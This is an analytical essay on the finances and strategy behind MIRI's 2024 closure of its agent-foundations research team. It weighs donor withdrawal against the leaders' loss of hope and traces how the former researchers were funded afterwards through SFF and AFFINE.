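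The anonymous donor had also given MIRI about $1 million in ether in 2017, and overtook Open Philanthropy as its largest supporter. MIRI announced both 2021 gifts a few months after saying publicly that the 2017 research directions had largely failed. The donors may have decided earlier, and MIRI published no account of their reasons. But people who give this much to an organisation that has just lost faith in its main project are probably backing its staff or its cause more than any one line of research. The gifts are therefore weak evidence that donors valued agent foundations.

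The yearly limit on MIRI's use of the MKR gift does not explain why it cut a team, because the limit left MIRI with more money than it spent. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025), MIRI began 2024 with $10.7 million free of donor restrictions. Another $2.5 million of the MKR gift became available that year, so MIRI could have spent $13.2 million without any new donations, but it spent $6.5 million.

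MIRI sold the tokens after receiving them, so the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 did not reduce the value of that gift, but it may have reduced later gifts. Donors with cryptocurrency fortunes have tended to give MIRI substantial sums in boom years, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). A donor who lost half a fortune in 2022 could have stopped giving without changing their opinion of MIRI.

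### Which donations fell

Donations to MIRI fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022. The whole drop can be attributed to three donors, because two cryptocurrency gifts and Open Philanthropy's payment made up about $24.4 million of the 2021 figure. Everyone else gave about $1.4 million that year, slightly less than all of MIRI's donors together gave in 2022. Two of the three donors had made exceptionally large gifts that nobody would have expected them to repeat every year, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that donors lost confidence in MIRI.

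MIRI's funding had been concentrated in this way for years. Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the anonymous investor provided about 70 percent of the $51.6 million that MIRI received in donations from 2016 to 2021, and many people gave the rest. Total donations in any one year therefore depended mostly on what one or two donors decided, and are weak evidence of what donors in general thought of MIRI.

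The smaller donors did give less later, and donations fell to $1.2 million in 2023 and half that in 2024. But MIRI was not asking for much, and it held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI (2020) explained that it was skipping that year's fundraiser because its research was in transition, it had already received strong support, and it preferred to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. Researchers' doubts clearly reduced the amount of money they asked for here, although the doubts concerned the 2017 research directions. MIRI's next fundraiser raised $3.4 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards, but by then the money was for communications and policy.

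The lack of fundraisers does not fully explain the later fall in funding, some of which could easily reflect a real loss of interest. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020 either, yet by December of that year it had received about $900,000 from SFF and $1.1 million from donors other than SFF and Open Philanthropy. Large grantmakers do not wait for a public appeal, and Buterin had given without one.

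In the one documented case of a grant that disappointed MIRI, it expected $600,000 at its 2019 fundraiser from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, but received $300,000. Such a shortfall would be expected if funders were withdrawing, but it was small and came just as Open Philanthropy was making its largest grant to MIRI. MIRI described its overall position that spring as unexpectedly good.

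### What the team cost

MIRI did not publish a budget for its agent-foundations team, but the team's size and pay allow a rough estimate. *Our Team*, MIRI's staff page from around the time of the closure, lists five full-time researchers who worked on the theory of agency: Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. MIRI's return for 2023 puts Garrabrant's salary and benefits at about $207,000. At that rate, five researchers would cost about $1.03 million a year, which is 16 percent of MIRI's 2024 spending and 7 percent of its net assets at the end of that year.

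Both numbers could be wrong. MIRI described its list of researchers as incomplete, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts ten, twice as many. But Fallenstein seems to have drawn a full year's salary in 2024, so fewer than five people may have left in June.

The cost per person might also be lower than $207,000. Form 990 names only officers and the best-paid employees, so researchers not listed there probably earned less. MIRI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) reports about $4.9 million in pay and benefits and 28 employees over the year, an average of $175,000 each. Some of the 28 worked for only part of the year, so a full year's work cost more than that. A commenter under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* suggested that $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, would pay an alignment researcher's full salary. That is a useful lower limit, although the commenter was proposing a level of sponsorship,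 not estimating what an employer pays.

A researcher also needs an office, accountants and managers. For 2026, MIRI (2025) budgeted $2.6 million for operations and $5.5 million for research and outreach, or 47 cents on operations for each dollar of other work. If the team's share of these costs is included, each person would have cost about $304,000.

| Researchers | Cost of each | Yearly cost of the team | Share of 2024 spending | Share of net assets, end of 2024 |
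|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $120,000 (commenter's salary figure) | $0.60 million | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | $175,000 (MIRI's average) | $0.87 million | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | $207,000 (Garrabrant in 2023) | $1.03 million | 16% | 7% |
| 5 | $304,000 (with overheads) | $1.52 million | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | $207,000 | $2.07 million | 32% | 14% |
| 10 | $304,000 (with overheads) | $3.04 million | 47% | 20% |

The last row is hard to believe, because it attributes nearly half of MIRI's spending to the team in a year when MIRI was also building up two other teams. Overheads also probably don't belong in an estimate of what MIRI saved by closing the team, because it still had to pay its accountants and most of its rent. The second and third rows are the most plausible, and the difference between them is small compared with what MIRI had in the bank.

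MIRI's own rule about reserves is a stricter test of whether it could afford the team. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted almost 2.3 years at the midpoint of the $6.5 million to $7 million it planned to spend in 2025. Spending another $1.03 million a year on the team would have shortened that by about four months, to slightly less than two years, just below MIRI's target. Even on the most expensive assumption, the assets would have lasted more than a year and a half, longer than the reserves MIRI had been happy with in 2019.

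MIRI could have kept the team, but to stay above two years of reserves it would have had to hire a little more slowly elsewhere or raise some money. A single year's release from the MKR gift would have paid for the team twice over, and the final $5.6 million could have kept it going for about five years.

An organisation that cuts a team because it fears a shortage of money would normally spend less afterwards, but MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, its first full year without the agent foundations team, up from $6.5 million in 2024. It moved money from that team's work to other work that its leaders thought more useful, and it would have faced the same choice with twice the reserves. A cautious manager might still have closed the team for financial reasons, because in 2023 MIRI took in $1.9 million and spent $6.9 million, which no charity can do indefinitely. MIRI also did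 not know whether donors who had supported its research would support the new strategy.

### What general support conceals

The calculation gives a rough estimate of what agent foundations cost in one year. It is much harder to work out how much of any donor's money reached that work, because nearly all of the large grants were general support.

In the years when Open Philanthropy gave most, MIRI worked mainly on research other than agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's list of planned activities for its 2019 grant included alignment research, a summer programme for visiting researchers, workshops for computer scientists and internships. MIRI ran eight of those four-and-a-half-day workshops in 2019 and used them to recruit staff. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, and much of the work was programming in Haskell. From 2018 to 2021, the highest-paid employee in MIRI's returns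 was Edward Kmett, a Haskell specialist who was trying to make programming languages more reliable. His pay and benefits in 2021 were about $610,000, nearly 60 percent of the estimated cost of the whole agent-foundations team in 2024.

Spending on the theory could therefore have stayed the same while MIRI's total grew. A theory team that cost $1 million a year would have taken nearly half of MIRI's spending in 2017 and 13 percent in 2020. The extra money would have paid for programmers, so the rise in the total would not show that donors had become keener on agent foundations.

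Even a complete breakdown of MIRI's spending would not show how much a particular grant helped the theorists, because that depends on what MIRI would have done without the grant. MIRI's leaders would have known this, but their accountants could not record it. If MIRI had decided to keep the theorists whatever happened and to spend any extra money on engineers, another $1 million from Open Philanthropy would have added nothing to agent foundations, even if the accounts attributed 13 percent of all spending to it. If the theorists were instead the people MIRI's leaders were most willing to lose, all of them could have lost their jobs in a $1 million shortfall.

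Donors can avoid the problem by restricting their gifts to one project. AI Impacts, a research group on the likely effects of AI, was part of MIRI but raised its own funds this way. According to *MIRI updates*, MIRI's leaders considered the same arrangement for the agent-foundations team in 2024 but decided against it. If they had gone ahead, donors could have funded the theory alone, and the sums they gave would have directly measured how much they wanted it.

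### What a missing grant means

Open Philanthropy's database would show the same gap in 2022 whether Open Philanthropy had refused an application from MIRI, a grants officer had informally told MIRI not to apply, or MIRI had never thought of asking. The first two would both be funder withdrawal, but after an informal warning MIRI might truthfully say it had never been rejected. If MIRI never asked, that could be researcher retreat, or MIRI could have had enough money.

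Some gaps in the grant records clearly don't indicate a loss of support, such as the one in 2018, when an earlier grant was still paying out. The dates in the databases can also mislead. Open Philanthropy added money to its 2019 grant in November of that year and updated the amount on the page, but kept February as the award date. A reader relying on that date would place the added money nine months too early, which matters for working out whether a donor changed its mind before or after the researchers did.

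No application or refusal from 2022 has been published, so the best evidence is how much MIRI needed the money. It had more than four years of spending in reserve at the end of 2021 and more than two at the end of 2024. In those years, even a grantmaker who admired MIRI's work had a good reason to give to someone else, and MIRI had little reason to ask. The gap in grants is more informative in 2025, when MIRI expected its reserves to fall to about $10 million, well below its target, but by then the agent-foundations team had been gone for more than a year.

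## What MIRI said about its own research

MIRI had the money to keep its agent-foundations team, so it probably closed the team because of what its leaders thought of the work. They discussed their views in public many times between 2020 and 2024, and their usual complaint was that alignment research was moving too slowly. But they first said this about the 2017 research directions, and only later about agent foundations.

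### The failure of the 2017 research directions

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little until the network does well at its task. No one designs the reasoning that results, so it is hard to tell what a trained system is doing or why. In 2017 MIRI set out to find a way to build capable AI without gradient descent, one that would produce systems whose reasoning people could follow. It kept most of the work secret, and outsiders still can't judge how far it got.

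In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on this programme but disappointment with the concrete results. In MIRI's update for 2020, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others turned to different experiments.

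MIRI was much more positive about agent foundations in the same update. It chose two theories of agency, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of the year. The standard model gives an agent a fixed boundary, with information coming in and actions going out. Garrabrant let the boundary depend on how one divides up the situation, so a company, for example, could count as one agent dealing with its customers or as hundreds of employees dealing with one another.

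The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which concerns learners that have not considered the right hypothesis. An ordinary learner in that position tends to become confident in whichever wrong hypothesis best fits the evidence. Any agent that is part of the world it studies is likely to be in that position, because it is too small to hold a complete model of it. MIRI would hardly have singled out this work if its leaders had just concluded that agent foundations had failed.

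One forum user took the 2020 update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was scaling back the 2017 directions and "not scaling back work on the set of projects linked to agent foundations". The user's very broad definition of agent foundations covered any attempt to understand agency at a basic level, including the 2017 directions.

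MIRI's later account agrees with Bensinger's. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that its agent-foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but that it hadn't tried to expand the team. MIRI had more money in those years than ever before. Its leaders still thought the theory was worth funding, but apparently didn't think more theorists would help much.

### Work under a deadline

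Soares said slow progress was part of the reason for losing hope in the 2017 directions. He argued that alignment research has to be ready before people build the first AI systems as capable as themselves, and that researchers should drop a project that is going too slowly for one with a real chance of finishing in time, even if the slow project's theory may be sound.

Suppose a slow project has a 50 percent chance of being right and needs 20 years, while a quick one has a 10 percent chance and needs five. The invented figures below show what can happen when people come to expect advanced AI sooner.

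| When people expect advanced AI | Project | Chance the theory is right | Chance of having enough time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Slow | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Later | Quick | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Sooner | Slow | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Sooner | Quick | 10% | 70% | 7% |

A quick project can become a higher priority than a slow one even if nobody has changed their mind about either theory. Soares and many of his colleagues, for example, still had some hope in the theory behind the 2017 directions when they stopped making it their main focus. Dropping research for this reason is therefore weak evidence that the research was bad.

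Open Philanthropy's advisers had reasoned in much the same way about deep learning in 2016, so donors and research directors could have independently turned against the same project because of the deadline argument.

The argument assumes that unfinished work is worthless, but other researchers might be able to use half a theory. It also requires a better project to switch to, which MIRI did not have in December 2020. Its leaders were still choosing between housing many small projects, looking for one new approach, and carrying over ideas from the old one. The argument gave leaders with limited time a good reason to work on something else themselves. It was a weaker reason to close a small team that MIRI could easily afford, because a mathematician who stops working on decision theory may not be much use on the alternative.

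It also assumes that people can predict how fast research will go. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update objected that major conceptual advances often come suddenly, as Einstein's did in 1905 after years in which physicists seemed stuck because they all shared the same wrong idea. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The point about how little anyone had tried is fair, but the historical example is selective, since people remember Einstein and forget the many researchers who worked alone on strange ideas and found nothing.

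### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky was becoming more pessimistic about every approach to the alignment problem. In late 2021 he wrote that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay that presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was not going to solve the problem, and that people should try to improve humanity's chances a little without expecting to succeed. MIRI had not solved it, but he did not regret that it had tried, because otherwise nobody would have known whether a serious effort might have been enough.

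Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that each doubling is worth one point whatever the starting odds. A project that raised the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent would score about the same as one that raised it from 10 percent to 18 percent. By this measure, a theory team with a very small chance of success could still be well worth its salaries, so the essay was not an argument for closing one.

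Yudkowsky rejected a kind of reasoning that people could use to defend slow theory. A theorist might say that if advanced AI comes soon, everyone is doomed anyway, so researchers may as well assume it will come late. Yudkowsky thought that people who make one such comfortable assumption go on to make others, and end up planning for a world they almost certainly don't live in. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 1 percent. But he allowed that the reasoning might justify one such assumption, and a theorist could answer that having enough time is the only one needed.

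Many readers could not tell how much of the essay was a joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger explained that the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was real. MIRI's researchers did not have to accept that view, and they could choose what to work on without approval from Soares or Yudkowsky. Five of them had answered a survey by Bensinger a year earlier, and their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI varied widely, at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

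According to Bensinger, by the middle of 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky had extended the deadline argument to everything MIRI had tried, which would include agent foundations. They thought the research had produced some results, but too slowly for any of it to make the difference between survival and extinction. This was about a year and a half after Soares gave up on the 2017 directions. Bensinger's account is second-hand, and he warned that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had checked it.

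Yet MIRI kept paying for the theory. Bensinger said that if MIRI saw significant hope in a research idea, it would put all its resources into it, as it had done with the 2017 directions. If it saw only a "tiny scrap of hope", it would make sure the idea got funding, either by employing the researcher or by helping to find an outside donor. No idea met the higher standard at the time, but several met the lower one, so MIRI supported a number of small efforts without committing fully to any. In 2023 it was still paying for Garrabrant's research, including retreats and workshops, and three full-time staff were working on a surviving branch of the 2017 programme.

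MIRI also had trouble finding good uses for the money it already had. In a February 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said he was not quite sure what it would do with another $50 million. It was holding on to a large cryptocurrency donation until it could think of a helpful way to spend it. This is strong evidence that a loss of hope, rather than a lack of willing donors, was limiting MIRI's research. A shortage of suitable people may have contributed, since MIRI said it badly wanted to hire researchers with promising new ideas but rarely found any.

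### The turn to policy

In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and said that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon explained why in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought they were the best way to achieve this.

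Two things had changed. First, MIRI had even less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AI as capable as people would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, but that included one forecast of 52.

The other change was that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The majority leader had opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they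 thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. Because MIRI was comparing plans, it could have stopped prioritizing agent foundations even if its opinion of the theory had not changed. None of the reasons in the update concerns donors' opinions or a shortage of money.

Bourgon recorded in a note a further objection from Soares and Yudkowsky, who believed that people should not try to solve the technical problem at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, for example by copying them into computers, and to leave alignment to the resulting, more intelligent people. A pause in AI development would solve the deadline problem but would not by itself answer this objection.

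In a separate note, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on the update, disagreed with the new priorities. She supported some short-term work on policy and communication, but thought MIRI was best at research and should keep a substantial focus on it. She wanted more experimental researchers, and thought MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. She also doubted that regulation would make much progress within one to three years, and expected more from persuading AI companies and academic researchers. She wanted technical research to become more useful to regulators, so even her dissent did not defend the agent-foundations team's existing work.

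In January, MIRI said that it would continue its alignment research and expand its research staff, and it did not announce that it would close the team. Its April newsletter repeated that it was still supporting technical research. Its leaders were probably already discussing the team's future by April, since Demski recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process took up much of the research time available in the first half of the year. MIRI's public statements can therefore lag well behind its leaders' thinking, so they give only the latest date by which the leaders could have lost hope.

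### The end of the agent-foundations team

MIRI announced the decision on 14 June in its *June 2024 Newsletter*. The team's members, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced quickly, the two had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and had turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not suggest that anyone was disappointed with its mathematics.

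MIRI's leaders could pay for the agent foundations team from general support, so the team did not have to persuade a donor each year, but it needed someone senior to want it. A MIRI employee later wrote that projects there rarely had a chance without an owner who had a clear vision for them, and that different people championed different projects. When Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope, nobody else in the leadership seems to have taken over as the team's champion.

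MIRI's leaders considered two ways of keeping the team. One was to change its focus, perhaps to something like what Thiergart had suggested in January, though MIRI did not say what the new focus would have been. The other was to let the team become an independent group that raised its own restricted donations, as AI Impacts did, with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, receiving the money and handling the accounts.

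MIRI said only that parting ways had "made the most sense". Loss of hope explains well why its leaders stopped paying the team out of MIRI's own funds, but not fully why they refused to host it. Donors who believed in the work would have paid for it through restricted gifts, and MIRI would have provided little beyond administration. Its leaders must have had some other reason, or thought that even administration was too much trouble for research they no longer believed in.

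One possible reason for the separation is that the team would be better off elsewhere. A commenter on MIRI's announcement first thought the decision was very bad and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that it would be healthier for the researchers to work somewhere devoted to agent foundations, where they could set their own agendas and control their own budget, than to stay in an organisation that had no hope for their work. Another commenter thought separation would let MIRI be more controversial and let the researchers raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

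Another commenter saw a contradiction in MIRI's position. MIRI wanted to stop AI development to gain time, and presumably someone would have to use that time to solve the problems that agent foundations was about, yet MIRI did not even host research that would be useful if its policy succeeded. The deadline argument is weakest here, because a long pause would remove the deadline.

Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects whether or not their value depended on a pause. Its leaders lacked hope in agent foundations in particular, so the deadline was not the whole reason. They also seem to have preferred other research even for a world with plenty of time, perhaps because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that unenhanced people could solve the problem. MIRI never explained this part of its reasoning in detail.

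Six months later MIRI was still doing some alignment research of other kinds, though a member of its communications team wrote under *What is MIRI currently doing?* (2024) that it was doing "much less than before".

### Whose retreat it was

The explanation that researchers retreated fits MIRI's leaders well. They said for years that they were losing hope, made no effort to expand the agent foundations team when they had plenty of money, and closed it after deciding that policy work had better prospects. They had also given up on their largest research programme in late 2020, before Open Philanthropy's last grant ran out.

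Judging by what they wrote, the researchers themselves do not seem to have retreated from agent foundations. Demski, who says that MIRI "eliminated" the team, planned to continue the work. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that continuing would be better than switching to something else, so some of those who remained at MIRI evidently thought the work worth doing. Other former members also planned to continue, according to MIRI's announcement, and soon had to look for money elsewhere.

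Demski mainly studied when a self-modifying agent will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is a form of the original agenda's question about trusting a more intelligent successor, and people face much the same problem when deciding whether to trust an advanced AI system. Demski considered this the most important problem to work on and did not describe it as hopeless.

Demski's complaints about MIRI concerned its secrecy. Demski felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive research, because it was hard to see how results that hardly anyone could read would do any good, and the lack of outside feedback slowed the work. Some people at MIRI thought secrecy made research faster. If Demski was right, the leaders' own publication rules may have caused some of the slowness that discouraged them, although MIRI published far more of its agent foundations work than of its work on the 2017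 directions.

In June 2024, MIRI's leaders gave up on research that at least some of its researchers still wanted to do, so it is misleading to say that "the researchers gave up". The distinction is less clear because Soares and Yudkowsky were also researchers and had helped to create the field. Their loss of hope therefore counts as an expert judgment, as an ordinary manager's would not. But by 2023 neither was regularly doing technical research of his own, and the people who did it every day came to a different conclusion.

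Around the time of MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, when its agent-foundations team no longer existed, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had been great successes. A MIRI employee replied that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time". The employee thought it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but admitted that the push had produced essentially nothing.

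This was one employee's opinion, and employees who answer a donor's questions have a reason to speak well of past work. Still, the opinion is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI closed the team because the research was poor. Someone can consistently believe that agent foundations was an excellent investment in 2014, when advanced AI seemed decades away, and a bad one in 2024.

### Did MIRI expect donors to refuse?

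MIRI's leaders might have closed the team partly because they expected donors not to fund it. They knew the major grantmakers well, and Open Philanthropy had explained to them in detail in 2016 why it doubted the research. If they thought restricted donations would never cover the salaries, they had a good reason not to offer the team fiscal sponsorship. In that case, donors would have influenced the decision without receiving an application.

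No published document supports the view that worries about funding led to MIRI's decision. MIRI's announcement, the strategy update and Bensinger's comments all attribute the decision to a lack of hope in the research, and Demski doesn't mention any donor's refusal as a reason for it. The nearest thing to evidence is a comment under the announcement, in which an outsider asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were going to eat. The comment shows that at least one outsider worried about the team's income, but not what MIRI's leaders expected.

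MIRI might well have kept quiet about any such fears, because saying in public that donors had no interest in the team would have hurt the researchers just as they were about to look for money. Saying that alignment research was too slow would also have been more convenient for MIRI, because its case for halting AI development depends on that claim. But its leaders did not invent the claim for this purpose, since they had been saying much the same thing since 2020, about three years before they made policy their priority.

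MIRI's other decisions also make it unlikely that worry about pleasing donors was the main reason. It had enough in reserve to pay the team for years, and keeping the kind of work donors had supported would have been safer than replacing it with a campaign they might not support at all. In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI was uncertain about its future funding, and much of that uncertainty came from its own choice of the new strategy.

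The employee who defended the team also said that MIRI's leaders usually decided whether a project was worth doing before looking for the resources to do it. They normally had discretionary money, and they knew people who might fund a particular project if that money ran short. If they decided about agent foundations this way, they would have rejected it before looking for a donor. The fiscal sponsorship option is an exception because it depended on outside money from the start, and MIRI's reason for turning it down is still unknown.

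## What happened when agent-foundations researchers sought money elsewhere

MIRI's agent-foundations researchers lost their jobs at the end of June 2024, and at least some of them asked other donors to fund the same work. Those donors had to judge the researchers without relying on MIRI's reputation or reserves. SFF's grant list for 2024 shows one award to a former member of the team, for $103,000. In 2025 SFF recommended about $840,000 for projects connected with the team, most of it for one person's programme. That total was not far below what the whole team had probably cost MIRI in a year.

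### The researchers after MIRI

Abram Demski asked the public for support after a little over a month out of work. Applying for grants and jobs had taken up research time and brought in no money. Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where people pledge a monthly sum to someone whose work they like, and preferred this to regularly justifying the research in grant applications. One supporter soon pledged $500 a month, but it would take 20 such supporters to provide $120,000 a year, and Demski did not expect Patreon to become the main source of income. A well-wisher also pointed out that US donors could deduct their gifts from tax if Demski raised money through a charity, the kind of practical problem MIRI had spared its employees.

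A supporter of the team was meanwhile looking for a fiscal sponsor, and expected to find one for most of its members. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Another supporter thought they shouldn't try to agree, and recommended an umbrella organisation in which each person could follow their own ideas. That may well be the best way to do this kind of research, but it makes fundraising harder, because a donor has to form an opinion of each researcher. The umbrella organisation became the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE).

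Sam Eisenstat's funding is the easiest to follow because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its awards. SFF's method is fairly favourable to unusual research, because an applicant can do well with one enthusiastic recommender and several sceptical ones. Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and Jaan Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to rely on each recommender. Software then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever they value most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

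The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000 for Eisenstat, about 0.5 percent of the $19 million that SFF recommended. All of it came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three people. The six recommenders on the Main Track, who allocated more than half of the money, gave Eisenstat nothing.

A year later Eisenstat received much more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, the twentieth largest of 88 awards. This time the Main Track contributed the most, $251,000. Two of that track's six recommenders were MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares. SFF did not publish individual recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Soares, who had lost hope in the team's line of research, supported Eisenstat, a former member of that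 team.

SFF named two charities, MIRI and Ashgro, to receive half the money each. Ashgro handles the accounts of projects that are not charities themselves. MIRI had decided against sponsoring the whole team as an independent group, but it was evidently willing to take restricted money for one member's research, so paperwork is unlikely to have been its only objection in 2024.

Neither of SFF's lists includes an award in the name of Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein or Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They may have shared in AFFINE's grants, found private donors or jobs, or stopped doing the research. Demski, at least, was still working on it in mid-2026, and said a new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made it much easier to keep making progress.

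Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on the alignment problem at MIRI for about seven years but was no longer up to date with the field, had become more pessimistic. In a comment on AFFINE's fundraising page *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guessed that the problem is too hard for people to solve any time soon, which is close to what Soares and Yudkowsky believe. The loss of hope therefore extended beyond MIRI's leaders. But Benson-Tilsen still thought that deep philosophical work on minds was probably necessary, and urged donors to support the project.

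### AFFINE's two grants

AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In 2025 SFF recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project called Algorithm Design. The total of $244,000 was 0.7 percent of the round's $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86 percent of the round as AI, so by that count AFFINE received about 0.8 percent of the AI money.

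$244,000 would fund one researcher for a year at the salaries MIRI paid, with a little left over, or two researchers at $120,000 each. Someone involved in AFFINE described the amounts it got from SFF as relatively small, and said individual researchers would probably have to keep applying separately. AFFINE had not yet replaced the institution the researchers lost, and was looking for someone who could make it a better home for the field.

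However, AFFINE's two grants together were the size of a typical SFF award in the 2025 round, where half were below about $240,000. But AFFINE had to divide the money among several people. The same amount given to one theorist would look like a sign of SFF's confidence.

AFFINE's support also came mainly from a few people. Of the $244,000, the Freedom Track provided $161,000, the Main Track $43,000, and a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates $40,000. The Main Track's members were much keener on Eisenstat, which suggests that they judged the applicants individually and did not simply reject the theory of agency as a subject.

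### Theorists outside the team

SFF had supported agent foundations outside MIRI before the team closed. In the second half of 2023, it published its awards together with those of Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also largely financed. The largest agent-foundations recipient was Orthogonal, then a new organisation, which was due $713,000 under SFF's rules for combining the two sources. That was nearly three times what AFFINE got two years later.

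By 2025 SFF was also supporting John Wentworth, who studies why different minds might divide the world into the same concepts, and his collaborator David Lorell. CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, received $140,000. The table gives the amounts due to recipients whose work clearly belongs to agent foundations in the broad sense. A dash means SFF listed no award.

| Recipient | Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | 2024 | 2025 |
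|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | – | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| AFFINE | – | – | $244,000 |
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | – | – |
| Wentworth | – | – | $258,000 |
| Lorell | – | – | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $266,000 | – | $210,000 |
| CORAL | – | – | $140,000 |
| Jha (agent foundations research) | $100,400 | – | – |
| **Total** | **$1.08 million** | **$0.10 million** | **$1.68 million** |
| **Share of the money distributed** | **5.1%** | **0.5%** | **4.8%** |

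The boundary of agent foundations is debatable. Live Theory, a project that received $128,000 in 2025, could count. So could part of the money for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli nonprofit that has supported Kosoy's research among other things. The association was due $339,900 in 2023 and $82,000 in 2025. If all of this money counted, the shares would be 6.7 percent in 2023 and 5.4 percent in 2025.

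On either count, agent foundations received about as large a share of SFF's money in 2025 as it had before MIRI closed its team. At MIRI's salaries, $1.68 million would pay eight or nine researchers for a year. If Tallinn and his recommenders had turned against the theory in the meantime, its share in 2025 should have been much smaller.

The low figure for 2024 is hard to interpret. Payor was on the lists in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024, perhaps because the first grant had not run out. Some researchers might have had money from the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF recommended $564,000 for that fund in late 2023, so part of Tallinn's money may have reached theorists who were not named on SFF's lists.

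All of these awards depend on one donor. SFF's recommenders change from year to year, but Tallinn supplied the money for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. The lists show that at least one wealthy person was still willing to fund agent foundations, but they don't show that donors in general were.

### Good Ventures' threshold

The largest donor in the field seems to have been unwilling to fund most agent-foundations work. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. He listed several categories that Good Ventures did not fund or did not fully fund, including organisations that it judged to be below its funding threshold "for whatever reason". His example of these was most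 agent-foundations work.

This is the clearest public statement that a major donor found the research not worth funding, but it came from Todd, not the donor. He wrote in a personal capacity and described the categories as his own. He was well informed, having just served on SFF's Main Track, but he did not say how he knew about the threshold or mention any application that Open Philanthropy had turned down. He also said Open Philanthropy could be wrong and that some projects it passed over might deserve money. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a similar judgment of agent foundations under either its old or new name.

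Todd's account fits Open Philanthropy's old doubts about MIRI's research, but those doubts had not stopped it from making grants. The threshold for funding may have risen since then. Suppose a donor scores every project on the good it does per dollar, and agent foundations scores 8. The donor will fund it when the threshold is 7 but not when it is 10, even if the score stays the same.

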